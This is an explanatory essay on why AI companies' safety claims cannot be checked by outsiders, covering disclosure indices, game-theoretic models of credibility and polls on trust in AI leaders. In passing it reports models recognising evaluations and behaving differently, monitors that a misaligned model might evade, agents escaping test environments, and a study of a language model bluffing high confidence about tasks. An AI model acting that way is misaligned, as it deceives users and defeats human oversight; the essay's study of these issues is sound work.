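# Public trust in unverifiable insider claims about AI safety and failures, and the role of incident disclosure

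## Why can outsiders not check what AI insiders say?

Companies that build artificial intelligence, their current and former employees, and the testers they hire all tell the public how safe it is, but most of the evidence behind their statements stays inside the companies. For example, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. It describes how the company confines its systems to sealed-off computers during research, tests and closely monitors them once its own staff begin to use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them to customers. Readers cannot inspect the sealed-off computers or find out what the monitoring caught or missed, although they can see how ChatGPT answers their own questions.

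An insider claim is a statement about an AI system by someone with non-public access to it. The claim is unverifiable if outsiders cannot inspect the evidence when they must decide whether to believe it, even if a release, leak or lawsuit later reveals that evidence. A relying party is anyone who must act on a claim that someone else made, such as a user, customer, investor or regulator. A claim's credibility is how far a given relying party is justified in believing it, given its source and the evidence offered. The same claim can therefore be more credible to a regulator who has read the company's files than to a customer who has not.

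### Who speaks, and about what

Most of these claims concern a model, the trained program that produces an AI system's text, code or images. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. An agent is a model connected by software to tools such as a web browser or a store of code, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Frontier developers use agents heavily themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, cites an insider claim from Anthropic of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026.

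Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from the developer's or user's instructions, goals or safety limits. Developers look for it in a test environment, a computer set-up, normally cut off from the outside world, where a model can act without real consequences. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it (laws define the word more narrowly). *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one example, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's own models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a faulty test environment leaves an agent with internet access that it never uses. Reporting an event means sending information about it to an authority, often in confidence, while disclosure means making the information public. A company may therefore report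 an incident in full without its customers learning of it.

The company has the widest view of its systems. It speaks through executives, blog posts and system cards, which are formal documents describing a system's abilities, risks and safety test results. An employee sees one part of the company closely. A former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly after they leave, because the field moves fast. A contracted tester sees what the contract allows. Other speakers have looser ties to these groups. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in October 2026 that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed", as Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune in *'We can't trust them completely'*. To judge that claim, a listener would want to know whether they saw this themselves or heard it from colleagues who did.

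Chan and Manning made a claim of danger, and OpenAI's account of its practices is a claim of safety. A third kind, a claim of failure, concerns a particular event, and one log file could settle it if the company released the file. A claim of danger concerns what might happen, so it rests on a known weakness and a judgement about what that weakness could lead to. A claim of safety is the hardest to support because it covers everything a system has done and will do.

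### What stands in the way of checking

Outsiders often cannot test a model because it has not been released. Frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Once a product is public, users run into its faults and companies often fix them. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal use entirely removes this pressure to fix faults, although internal models help to build later public ones.

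Even after a company releases a model, outsiders can check only some of the company's claims about it. Developers most often released notable models in 2025 through an API, an interface that takes a customer's request and returns an answer without exposing the program behind it, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that professional evaluators have mostly worked through the same kind of interface. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* identifies several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results that outsiders cannot reproduce, because they depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer. Simula found similar practices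 across the industry, though Anthropic gave more detail on some points than OpenAI and Google did.

AI companies own the records that would settle many claims. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists records that only developers hold: logs of users' conversations, safety incident reports, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test results. Some of this secrecy protects ordinary commercial interests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that disclosing the share of computing power a company gives to internal models could alert competitors to a new model well before its release.

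Security is another reason companies withhold information, and a partly sound one. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and their co-authors distinguish methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can describe at little risk, from safeguards such as monitors and filters. A precise description of a monitor could show an attacker, or a misaligned model, how to get past it. But Charnock and colleagues concede that developers may also withhold stress-test results because those results make the safeguards look weak. Outsiders cannot tell which motive explains an omission.

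Confidentiality agreements restrict what staff can disclose, and access terms restrict the outsiders whom companies let in. These limits weaken third-party assurance, in which an independent examiner publishes a conclusion meant to raise confidence in a claim among those who rely on it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment so far was redacted from the published text, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Legal caution also keeps companies' own promises vague, which makes them harder to prove false. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer cited by Inc. Russia, believes that companies avoid detailed public commitments partly because breaking one could bring a suit for deceptive advertising.

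Some insider claims would be hard to verify even if every company opened its files. Suppose a company states that its agents did nothing harmful last month. One bad log would refute the statement, but clean logs can only limit how wrong it might be, however many there are. If a share *p* of all logs is bad, the chance that *n* randomly drawn logs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. An auditor who draws 300 logs at random and finds them all clean can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one log in a hundred is bad.

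According to Anthropic's published figures, its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the platform must produce some 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If people read 50 transcripts drawn at random and found no problems, they could rule out only a share of bad transcripts above about 6 per cent. To rule out a share above one in a million, they would have to read about three million clean transcripts, and even a share of one in a million would mean 50 to 100 bad transcripts a week. The monitors select the 50 that Anthropic's staff read, so those transcripts are far more likely to contain problems than a random sample, but they give no information about what the monitors miss.

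Testing a model before use does not solve this problem. Models have become better at recognising when they are being evaluated and behaving differently, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent case in which standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than they would be for a bridge or a drug.

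### Trust and trustworthiness

People still decide whom to believe when they cannot check the claims themselves. Trust is a listener's readiness to rely on a speaker, and trustworthiness is whatever in the speaker would justify that readiness. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pressed this distinction in the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, and in later work. She thinks it is a mistake to aim for more trust as such, because trusting an untrustworthy speaker does harm. She argues instead for well-placed trust, which requires listeners to have some way of judging whether a speaker is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. She is also sceptical of openness as a cure, because publishing large amounts of information does little for people who cannot assess it, and in her view deception damages trust more than secrecy does.

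Some AI developers publish a model spec, which describes how they want their models to behave. According to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, if developers don't provide evidence that their models follow these specs, the public may trust models that don't follow them or avoid models that do. Careful developers have as much reason as their customers to be concerned about this, because without evidence the public can't tell their honest claims from a careless competitor's.

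### How much companies make public

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and their co-authors propose what developers should disclose about models in internal use, but they do not score developers. They drew on earlier research and existing system cards, sorted the items into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and weighed the benefits and risks of publishing each. They also collected examples of what is already public. OpenAI has stated that its researchers used its coding agent to monitor and debug a training run, and has described how it watches its internal agents for misalignment. Anthropic has disclosed that it ran a 24-hour round of stress tests before opening Mythos Preview to wide internal use, and that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity with the model. Charnock and colleagues prioritize plainer facts, such as what share of the changes to a model's training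 process a human expert reviews.

They also admit that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check the document. But they consider the incentive to mislead weak, because California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which leaves a written record that regulators can use later. This argument depends on contrary evidence eventually coming to light, and internal use makes that unlikely.

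By November 2026 AI companies had published more, but their disclosures were hard to compare. Pistillo and colleagues describe disclosure about internal agents as voluntary and sporadic, with each company choosing its own measures. Anthropic gives the share of its code that its model writes (over 90 per cent), while OpenAI gives days of agent work per day of human work (5.7). Their statements about monitoring are also limited in scope. Anthropic's assessment covers its "most-used internal platform", and OpenAI reports monitoring in "most" settings. Companies disclose even less about emergencies. Guidelight AI Standards, a group that promotes safe development practices, scored Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on their public documents. It looked at how they log and monitor their internal systems, whether they bring in independent auditors and, above all, whether they have a plan to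 contain a model that tries to escape human control. OpenAI did best and Anthropic and Meta worst, and Inc. Russia reports that most large developers had published no such plan. OpenAI replied that it has a shutdown procedure and has used it, and Google that the assessment did not reflect all its precautions, but outsiders cannot check either claim. Meta declined to say whether it has a plan.

For released models the evidence is more systematic. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they make public, from training data and computing power to risk tests, protocols for reporting security incidents and whistleblower protection. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven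 companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered the material for the other six, including Anthropic. The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and a middle group that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36. Developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how their models are used and what effects they have. They published many safety and capability tests, but usually with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a large overlap would mean that a model had seen the answers.

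The average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 points in a year, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the team replaced many indicators and made others stricter, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) urges caution about the fall for that reason. Some of the decline is real, though. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent, and AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped publishing the computing power and energy figures it had given in 2024.

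A company may also make a promise to a government without showing the public whether it kept it. In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on areas such as safety testing, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from these commitments, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Each indicator scored one if the documents showed that the company had met it, and zero otherwise. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, Apple came last with 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

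A zero in that study means that the researchers did not find enough public proof that the company had kept its promise. The company may have kept it in private, and it may have had good reason not to disclose how it secures its model weights. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The 53 per cent is therefore best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm at the end of 2024, and it does not cover the internal agents that now cause most concern.

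Agents that customers can already use are no easier to judge. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that, in an index of 30 leading AI agents, developers publish a system card for the agent itself in only four cases. They disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no data from third-party testing for 23.

Records of what has gone wrong are even thinner. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's report on Stanford's annual AI Index. The database includes only cases that somebody made public, so the rise could reflect more failures, more use or more attentive reporters. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, reviewed the public data in 2026. It found more information than ever on how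 people use AI, but still no way to tell how common harms and serious incidents are.

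## How much should an uncheckable claim change a listener's mind?

A regulator or customer who is told that a model is safe, but cannot see the evidence, still has to decide how much to believe the claim. Under Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, this depends on how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The ratio of those two likelihoods determines how far the listener's opinion should move. If the speaker would be equally likely to make the claim either way, the ratio is one and the listener's opinion should not change.

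### A safety claim and an admission

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is unsafe, and the company that built it then announces that it is safe. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) The listener thinks a company with a safe model would say this 98 per cent of the time, and a company with an unsafe model would say it 70 per cent of the time, either because it has missed the fault or because it is hiding it. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe, and companies call 882 of them safe. The other 100 are unsafe, and companies call 70 of them safe. So 70 of the 952 models called safe are unsafe, and the chance that this model is unsafe falls from 10 per cent to about 7.4 per cent.

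The same calculation is shorter in odds. The listener starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the model is unsafe, multiplies by 0.70/0.98, and gets about 0.079 to 1, or 7.4 per cent again. The announcement barely changed the listener's estimate because safe and unsafe companies mostly say the same thing. Silence, by contrast, should raise the estimate to 62.5 per cent, because only 18 makers of safe models stay quiet, compared with 30 makers of unsafe ones.

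Suppose the listener gives a 10 per cent chance that a company's agents caused a serious failure last month, and the company admits that they did. In this example, companies admit 30 per cent of real failures and make a false admission in 0.1 per cent of the other cases. Out of 1,000 companies, 30 make a true admission and about one makes a false one. The admission raises the chance of failure from 10 to about 97 per cent, even though the listener can inspect no more evidence than before.

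This result depends heavily on the 0.1 per cent figure. At 1 per cent, the same admission would leave the listener 77 per cent confident, and at 5 per cent, only 40 per cent. This is why a claim of danger is weaker evidence than a claim of failure. Hardly any company gains by inventing a break-in by its own software, but sceptics argue that a warning about a model's frightening abilities also advertises the model, and a company might issue one without much to back it.

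### The same sentence, different listeners

The 70 per cent figure is the listener's guess about how an unsafe company would behave. Listeners who agree about the model can still make different guesses about the company. The table varies only that guess, keeping the 10 per cent starting point and the 98 per cent figure fixed.

| Listener | How often the maker of an unsafe model would say "safe" | Chance of an unsafe model after hearing "safe" | Chance after the maker declines to say it |
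|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 20% | 2.2% | 82% |
| Middling | 70% | 7.4% | 62.5% |
| Distrustful | 95% | 9.7% | 22% |

Two regulators might each open an investigation whenever they put the chance that a model is unsafe above 5 per cent. If a company says its model is safe, a trusting regulator would close the file, while a distrustful one would send investigators. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, because they differ on how often unsafe companies say "safe". A regulator who thinks unsafe companies do so more than about 46 per cent of the time should investigate despite the announcement.

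A claim's credibility therefore depends on who is listening. Under these assumptions, a company's assurance of safety also cannot be strong evidence that it is unsafe. Even a listener who is certain that every unsafe company says "safe" ends up with a 10.2 per cent probability that the company is unsafe, hardly above the starting point, because nearly all safe companies say it too.

Ideally, the listener would base the 70 per cent on a track record, by counting how many past claims of the same kind turned out false. Insider claims about AI are rarely shown to be true or false, so estimates of 20 per cent and 95 per cent are both hard to refute. Economists have instead used the speaker's incentives to work out what would stop an unsafe company from claiming to be safe.

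### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something a receiver does not, where the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. It finds that when the two want different things, the sender never reveals the exact truth, and at most tells the receiver which of several broad ranges the truth falls in.

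Suppose every model has a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. The public wants to trust each model as much as its score warrants, and the company that made it wants 10 points more trust than that. The company cannot credibly announce the exact score, because a company whose model scored 60 would announce 70, and listeners would expect that. But it can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30". Listeners who hear "below 30" assume 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above 30" assume 65. A company whose model scored exactly 30 would like listeners to assume 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it does not care which message it sends. Companies with lower scores do better by saying "below 30" and those with higher scores do better by saying "above 30", so neither group gains by lying. If the company wanted 25 or more points of extra trust, no message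 would carry any information.

The value of an uncheckable claim depends on how far the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. A speaker can reveal everything to a listener who wants the same things, but if one side's gain is the other's loss, every outcome is equivalent to "babbling", the economists' word for messages that listeners rightly ignore.

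AI companies fall between these extremes. A company that wants the public to think its model is safe, whatever the truth, has no reason not to call it safe, and the 70 per cent in the example rises to 98. But a disaster would hurt the company too, so its interests come closer to the public's as the danger grows. On this model, a company's alarm about its own system deserves attention, while its reassurance could mean the system is anything from excellent to barely acceptable.

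The model also leaves out several things that matter for AI. It assumes one audience, but AI companies speak to regulators, investors, customers and staff at once, and a statement that pleases one group may worry another. It assumes the sender knows the truth, but developers often cannot predict how their own AI systems will behave in use. It also assumes false statements carry no penalty, but a company that lies about safety in public risks being sued for deceptive advertising and contradicted by its own employees.

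### Claims that cost something

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk as one end of a range, with statements that the speaker can withhold but cannot falsify at the other. Most real claims fall between the two, depending on how much the speaker would lose by lying.

The same company can make claims of both sorts. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) studied firms listed on the Chinese stock market that exaggerate their use of AI. They describe firms that use cautious language in annual reports, which bind them legally, and make much bolder claims in promotional videos and on social media. The study covers exaggerated claims to investors about ability, so its figures don't directly apply to safety claims. The pattern still suggests comparing a company's blog posts with what it is willing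 to put in a document it could be punished for.

The effort or risk of making a claim makes it believable only if it is greater for liars. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of this theory, takes its standard example from the economist Michael Spence. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree, so employers can learn something from it. The survey also compares diplomas with celebrity endorsements and with a friend's phone message. The applicant chooses which diplomas to show, but probably has not forged them. The manufacturer pays for the endorsement, and the celebrity's reputation may suffer if the product is bad. The phone message is free, and the friend can say anything in it, regardless of what they know.

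In AI, a benchmark score is like a diploma if others can reproduce it, an outside tester's published verdict is like an endorsement, and a blog post that promises careful monitoring is like the phone message. Wen and Guo point out that generative AI lets any company produce polished technical prose with almost no effort, whether or not it has the technology it describes. Li's 2025 study, which they cite, found that in about 10.8 per cent of the quarterly records of US public companies, the company talked about AI much more than its AI patents and research spending would suggest.

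Such a cost could separate safe companies from unsafe ones. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $30 million. A glossy safety report costs any company $1 million, so both safe and unsafe companies publish one, and readers learn nothing from it. Letting an outside examiner read the logs costs $5 million in staff time. An unsafe company also faces a 60 per cent chance that the examiner will find the fault, which would lose it $100 million. The safe company therefore lets the examiner in, while the unsafe one has a strong incentive to refuse.

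Many gestures that look costly don't help a listener tell a safe model from an unsafe one. A delayed release costs a company money in either case, and a large safety team shows that the company has money and perhaps that it is worried about safety. A more basic problem is that a signal can reveal only what the speaker knows. A company that has missed a fault in its model will invite examiners as confidently as one whose model has no fault. Such honest mistakes are more likely when a model can recognise a test and behaves well during it.

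An admission harms the speaker whether or not anyone checks it, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. American federal courts accept this reasoning in their rules of evidence. If a witness is unavailable, a court may still hear what that person said outside court, provided the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

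But company admissions often combine a statement against the company's interest with one in its favour, as in "Our agent left its test environment, and it did no harm." The listener in the first example should believe the first half almost completely and give the second half no more weight than any other assurance. The company also chooses which failures to admit. Admitting a small one may make the public less suspicious of a larger one, though that wouldn't make the small admission less true.

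### Reputation

A speaker who makes many claims has another reason to tell the truth, because listeners will then believe the next claim. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a listener who does not know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. Speakers earn credibility by giving accurate and valuable information over time, which can sustain long relationships without a contract. But Sobel also identifies when a speaker gains by sacrificing that credibility for one profitable lie.

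How much a good record proves depends on how likely a dishonest speaker would be to build the same record. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be honest or to lie in about one claim in five. Ten claims that turn out to be true raise the probability that the company is honest to about 90 per cent. But if a dishonest company would tell the truth about small matters and lie only about large ones, ten accurate statements about small matters leave that probability at 50 per cent.

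Customers can soon find out whether a company was right about the price, speed or coding skill of a released model, but they can rarely check its claims about how its agents behave inside the company. A good record on products is therefore little evidence about the claims that matter most for safety. A company can also gain more from lying as models become more capable, and if it believes it is close to a decisive lead, it has less reason to care what listeners will think of it in ten years. Large developers still have reasons to be honest, because they expect to deal with the same regulators and business customers for a long time, and their employees can leave and talk.

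Reputation also works badly if listeners cannot tell a lie from a mistake. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task and earns a fee if she hands the task over. She learns whether the agent was right only if she hands it over. The paper proves that fully honest reporting cannot last in its two-round game. If the user assumed the agent was honest, she would blame every failure on bad luck, so bluffing would not hurt the agent's reputation for honesty.

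They also put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that such reporting eliminated 68 per cent of the user's potential gain from delegating. Even a user who understood the agent's incentives could not have recovered most of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

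These results are about software reporting on itself, so the percentages do not transfer to companies, but it is also hard to tell a company's lies from its mistakes. If a company calls a model safe and the model then causes harm, the company can say its tests missed the fault, which will often be true. Listeners then have to judge both the company's honesty and its competence from that one event.

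### When the claim changes the opinion of the speaker

Listeners use their view of a speaker to judge a message, but the message also affects their view of the speaker. Someone who announces that the earth is flat, for example, loses credibility at once. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) explain and test it in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In the model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and no more accurate than a coin toss. After each report, the listener updates their beliefs about both the claim and the source.

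Two people can start with the same opinion of an AI company, hear the same claim from it, and end up trusting it to different degrees. For example, an optimist and a pessimist might both think there is a 50 per cent chance that the company is reliable. The optimist is 90 per cent sure that its model is safe, and the pessimist is only 10 per cent sure. When the company says the model is safe, the optimist becomes 96 per cent sure that it is, and 64 per cent sure that the company is reliable. The pessimist's confidence that the model is safe rises to 25 per cent, but their confidence that the company is reliable falls to 17 per cent. If the company then makes an unrelated claim that both had thought as likely to be true as false, the optimist will be 82 per cent confident in it and the pessimist 58 per cent.

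Collins and colleagues found something like this in people. They asked online participants to rate statements such as a nurse's advice to treat a severe cough with valium, or with plenty to drink. Participants thought better of a source after it said something expected. They clearly thought less of a source after an unexpected statement in one experiment, but the result was uncertain when the experiment was repeated. In a further experiment with 416 people, a neutral claim scored 0.64 points higher on a scale of 0 to 10 if the speaker had previously said something expected rather than unexpected. The effect is small and the topics were trivial, but Collins and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could feed political polarisation, because each side trusts people who disagree with it less. They also found that people sometimes took a claim from a disreputable source as evidence against the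 claim, which the coin-toss model rules out.

The coin toss is the part of the model that fits AI companies worst, because an unreliable company says "safe" nearly always, not half the time. If the listener assumes that an unreliable company says "safe" 95 per cent of the time, hearing it lowers even the optimist's trust in the company slightly, from 50 to 49 per cent. If a listener instead hears the company admit a failure, having thought there was a 10 per cent chance that one happened and that an unreliable company would admit to one only 5 per cent of the time, belief in the failure rises to 70 per cent and trust in the company rises from 50 to 67 per cent. In theory, then, a company can gain credibility by reporting its own failure, but experiments would be needed to show whether real audiences respond this way.

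The model also applies to employees' warnings. In the coin-toss example, if one employee reports something the listener thinks only 10 per cent likely, such as a hidden escape by one of the company's agents, belief in the escape rises to 25 per cent and trust in the employee falls from 50 to 17. If a second employee independently says the same, belief rises to 50 per cent and trust in each of them recovers to 33. With four independent reports, belief reaches 90 per cent and trust 60. The first person to report something strange therefore loses credibility and regains it only if others come forward, a pattern Madsen describes as a U-shaped trajectory.

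Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, show that an odd report from several independent witnesses can sometimes deserve more confidence than a plausible one. Unreliable witnesses might easily arrive at the same ordinary story by chance, but they are unlikely to all invent the same strange one. This argument depends on the witnesses being independent. Colleagues in one company read the same internal messages and share the same worries, so four employees who repeat one rumour provide little more evidence than one.

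### What silence means

Listeners also draw conclusions from what a company leaves out. According to a famous argument, these conclusions force companies to disclose everything. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misstate them. A sensible buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

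Economists call this process unravelling because it works down from the top. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 show their grades, employers will assume that the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by showing their grades too. The remaining students now average 2.45, so the next group shows theirs, and so on until only the very worst have nothing to gain from doing so.

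AI companies disclose too little for listeners to assume that a missing safety result is a bad one, judging by their low scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. If companies reliably published their safety results unprompted, that assumption would be sound and transparency laws would be unnecessary.

Milgrom's assumptions account for part of the gap. His salesman cannot lie, and his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders cannot verify that an AI company is telling the truth or that it has reported everything it knows. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and finds that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A developer that has run 200 tests can do the same with a reader who will look at only ten results. The reader can protect themselves only by assuming that each of the other 190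 results was no better than the worst of the ten.

The argument can also fail when some companies have no information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business itself. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can then pass for managers with no news. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and there is an even chance that a company has not measured its own. Every company that knows its score is below about 41 then stays silent, and listeners who understand this will rate a silent company at about 41. The cut-off drops to 24 if only one company in ten is uninformed, and to 9 if only one in a hundred is.

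Dye's theory fits much of what AI companies say about their own agents. Anthropic's staff read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitors flag, so the company could be sincere in saying it knows of no serious misbehaviour. The theory fails, however, in treating the chance of being uninformed as fixed, because an AI company decides how hard to look. If listeners excuse companies that stay silent because they have not tested, some companies will prefer not to test.

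Companies may also stay silent because disclosure costs too much. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Robert Verrecchia's 1983 finding that a fixed cost of disclosure is enough to stop the unravelling, and that a higher cost keeps more companies silent. On the same 0 to 100 scale, if publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, companies below 20 say nothing and listeners rate them at 10 on average. At a cost of 50 points, nobody publishes. Richarson also reports Verrecchia's later finding that companies disclose more readily when their information is more precise. This is a problem for AI safety, because test results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave, so companies may be less willing to publish them.

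AI companies do face such costs, since competitors and attackers also read what they publish. But the cost varies, whereas Verrecchia's model assumes it is fixed. A weak monitor is more dangerous to describe than a strong one, so the companies with the best security excuse for silence may also have the most to hide. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives a third reason for silence, which is that firms may be unsure what their audience wants to hear. A developer might find that evidence of its model's strong hacking skills attracts security customers but alarms regulators, and decide that it is safer to publish nothing.

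None of these theories easily explains why companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Smith notes that ordinary managers do this too, more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests that they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they wait.

A listener can learn more from a company's silence when the company must know the answer and could publish it without doing damage. A company may well not know how often its agents misbehave undetected, so its silence on that point means little. It knows exactly how its monitors work, but has a fair reason not to say. It must also know whether it has a plan for containing an escaped model, and a yes or no would give attackers almost nothing. When Meta declined to answer that question, Milgrom's suspicious buyer would have assumed that there was no plan. That assumption goes too far if Meta has a policy of refusing all such questions,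 but it is a better guess here than for most of what AI companies leave out.

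## Whom does the public believe about AI safety?

Opinion polls roughly measure what people think of AI companies before they hear any particular claim. Most Americans start out distrustful enough that a company's assurance of safety would hardly change their minds. When asked to choose between sources, people tend to prefer academics, who, like the public, can rarely see the evidence behind the companies' claims.

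### Trust in the companies and their leaders

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Three per cent trusted them a lot, 21 per cent some, 29 per cent not so much and 45 per cent not at all. News reports described the last two groups, 74 per cent in total, as distrusting these leaders. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

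A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September produced a similar figure on a different question. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent of the 1,277 adults polled online worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

These answers do not show whether people believe any particular statement. If the listener in the earlier example thought companies admit only 5 per cent of their real failures, rather than 30 per cent, an admission would still leave that listener about 85 per cent sure the failure happened. The 74 per cent who distrust AI leaders could therefore reasonably believe them when they admit a failure.

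YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question of 13 November about the heads of major AI companies, leaves the same gap, because "in general" prompts people to judge character. Other polls are more about the technology than the people who make it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

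In August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 about named executives, using the question "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). Distrust ranged from 65 per cent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 per cent for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. About 76 per cent distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and about 70 per cent distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI. Nadella's trust and distrust figures add up to 100, so the survey probably had no "don't know" option, and some of the distrust may come from people who had barely heard of the executives.

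Older voters, by contrast, seem to view Amodei less negatively than Altman. In Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's survey of 1,566 registered voters in early May, negative views outweighed positive ones by 33 points for Amodei and 51 for Altman. When asked which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 per cent chose none or were unsure. Google came first among the companies, with 10 per cent.

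### Researchers, executives and governments

Few surveys compare sources directly. The most relevant is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which asked 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted, while one respondent in five trusted nobody.

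The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published the poll. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 69 per cent of respondents would most trust AI researchers or international bodies, and that companies and their leaders scored significantly lower. The 69 per cent combines several kinds of source, so the gap between companies and any one of those sources is smaller than it looks.

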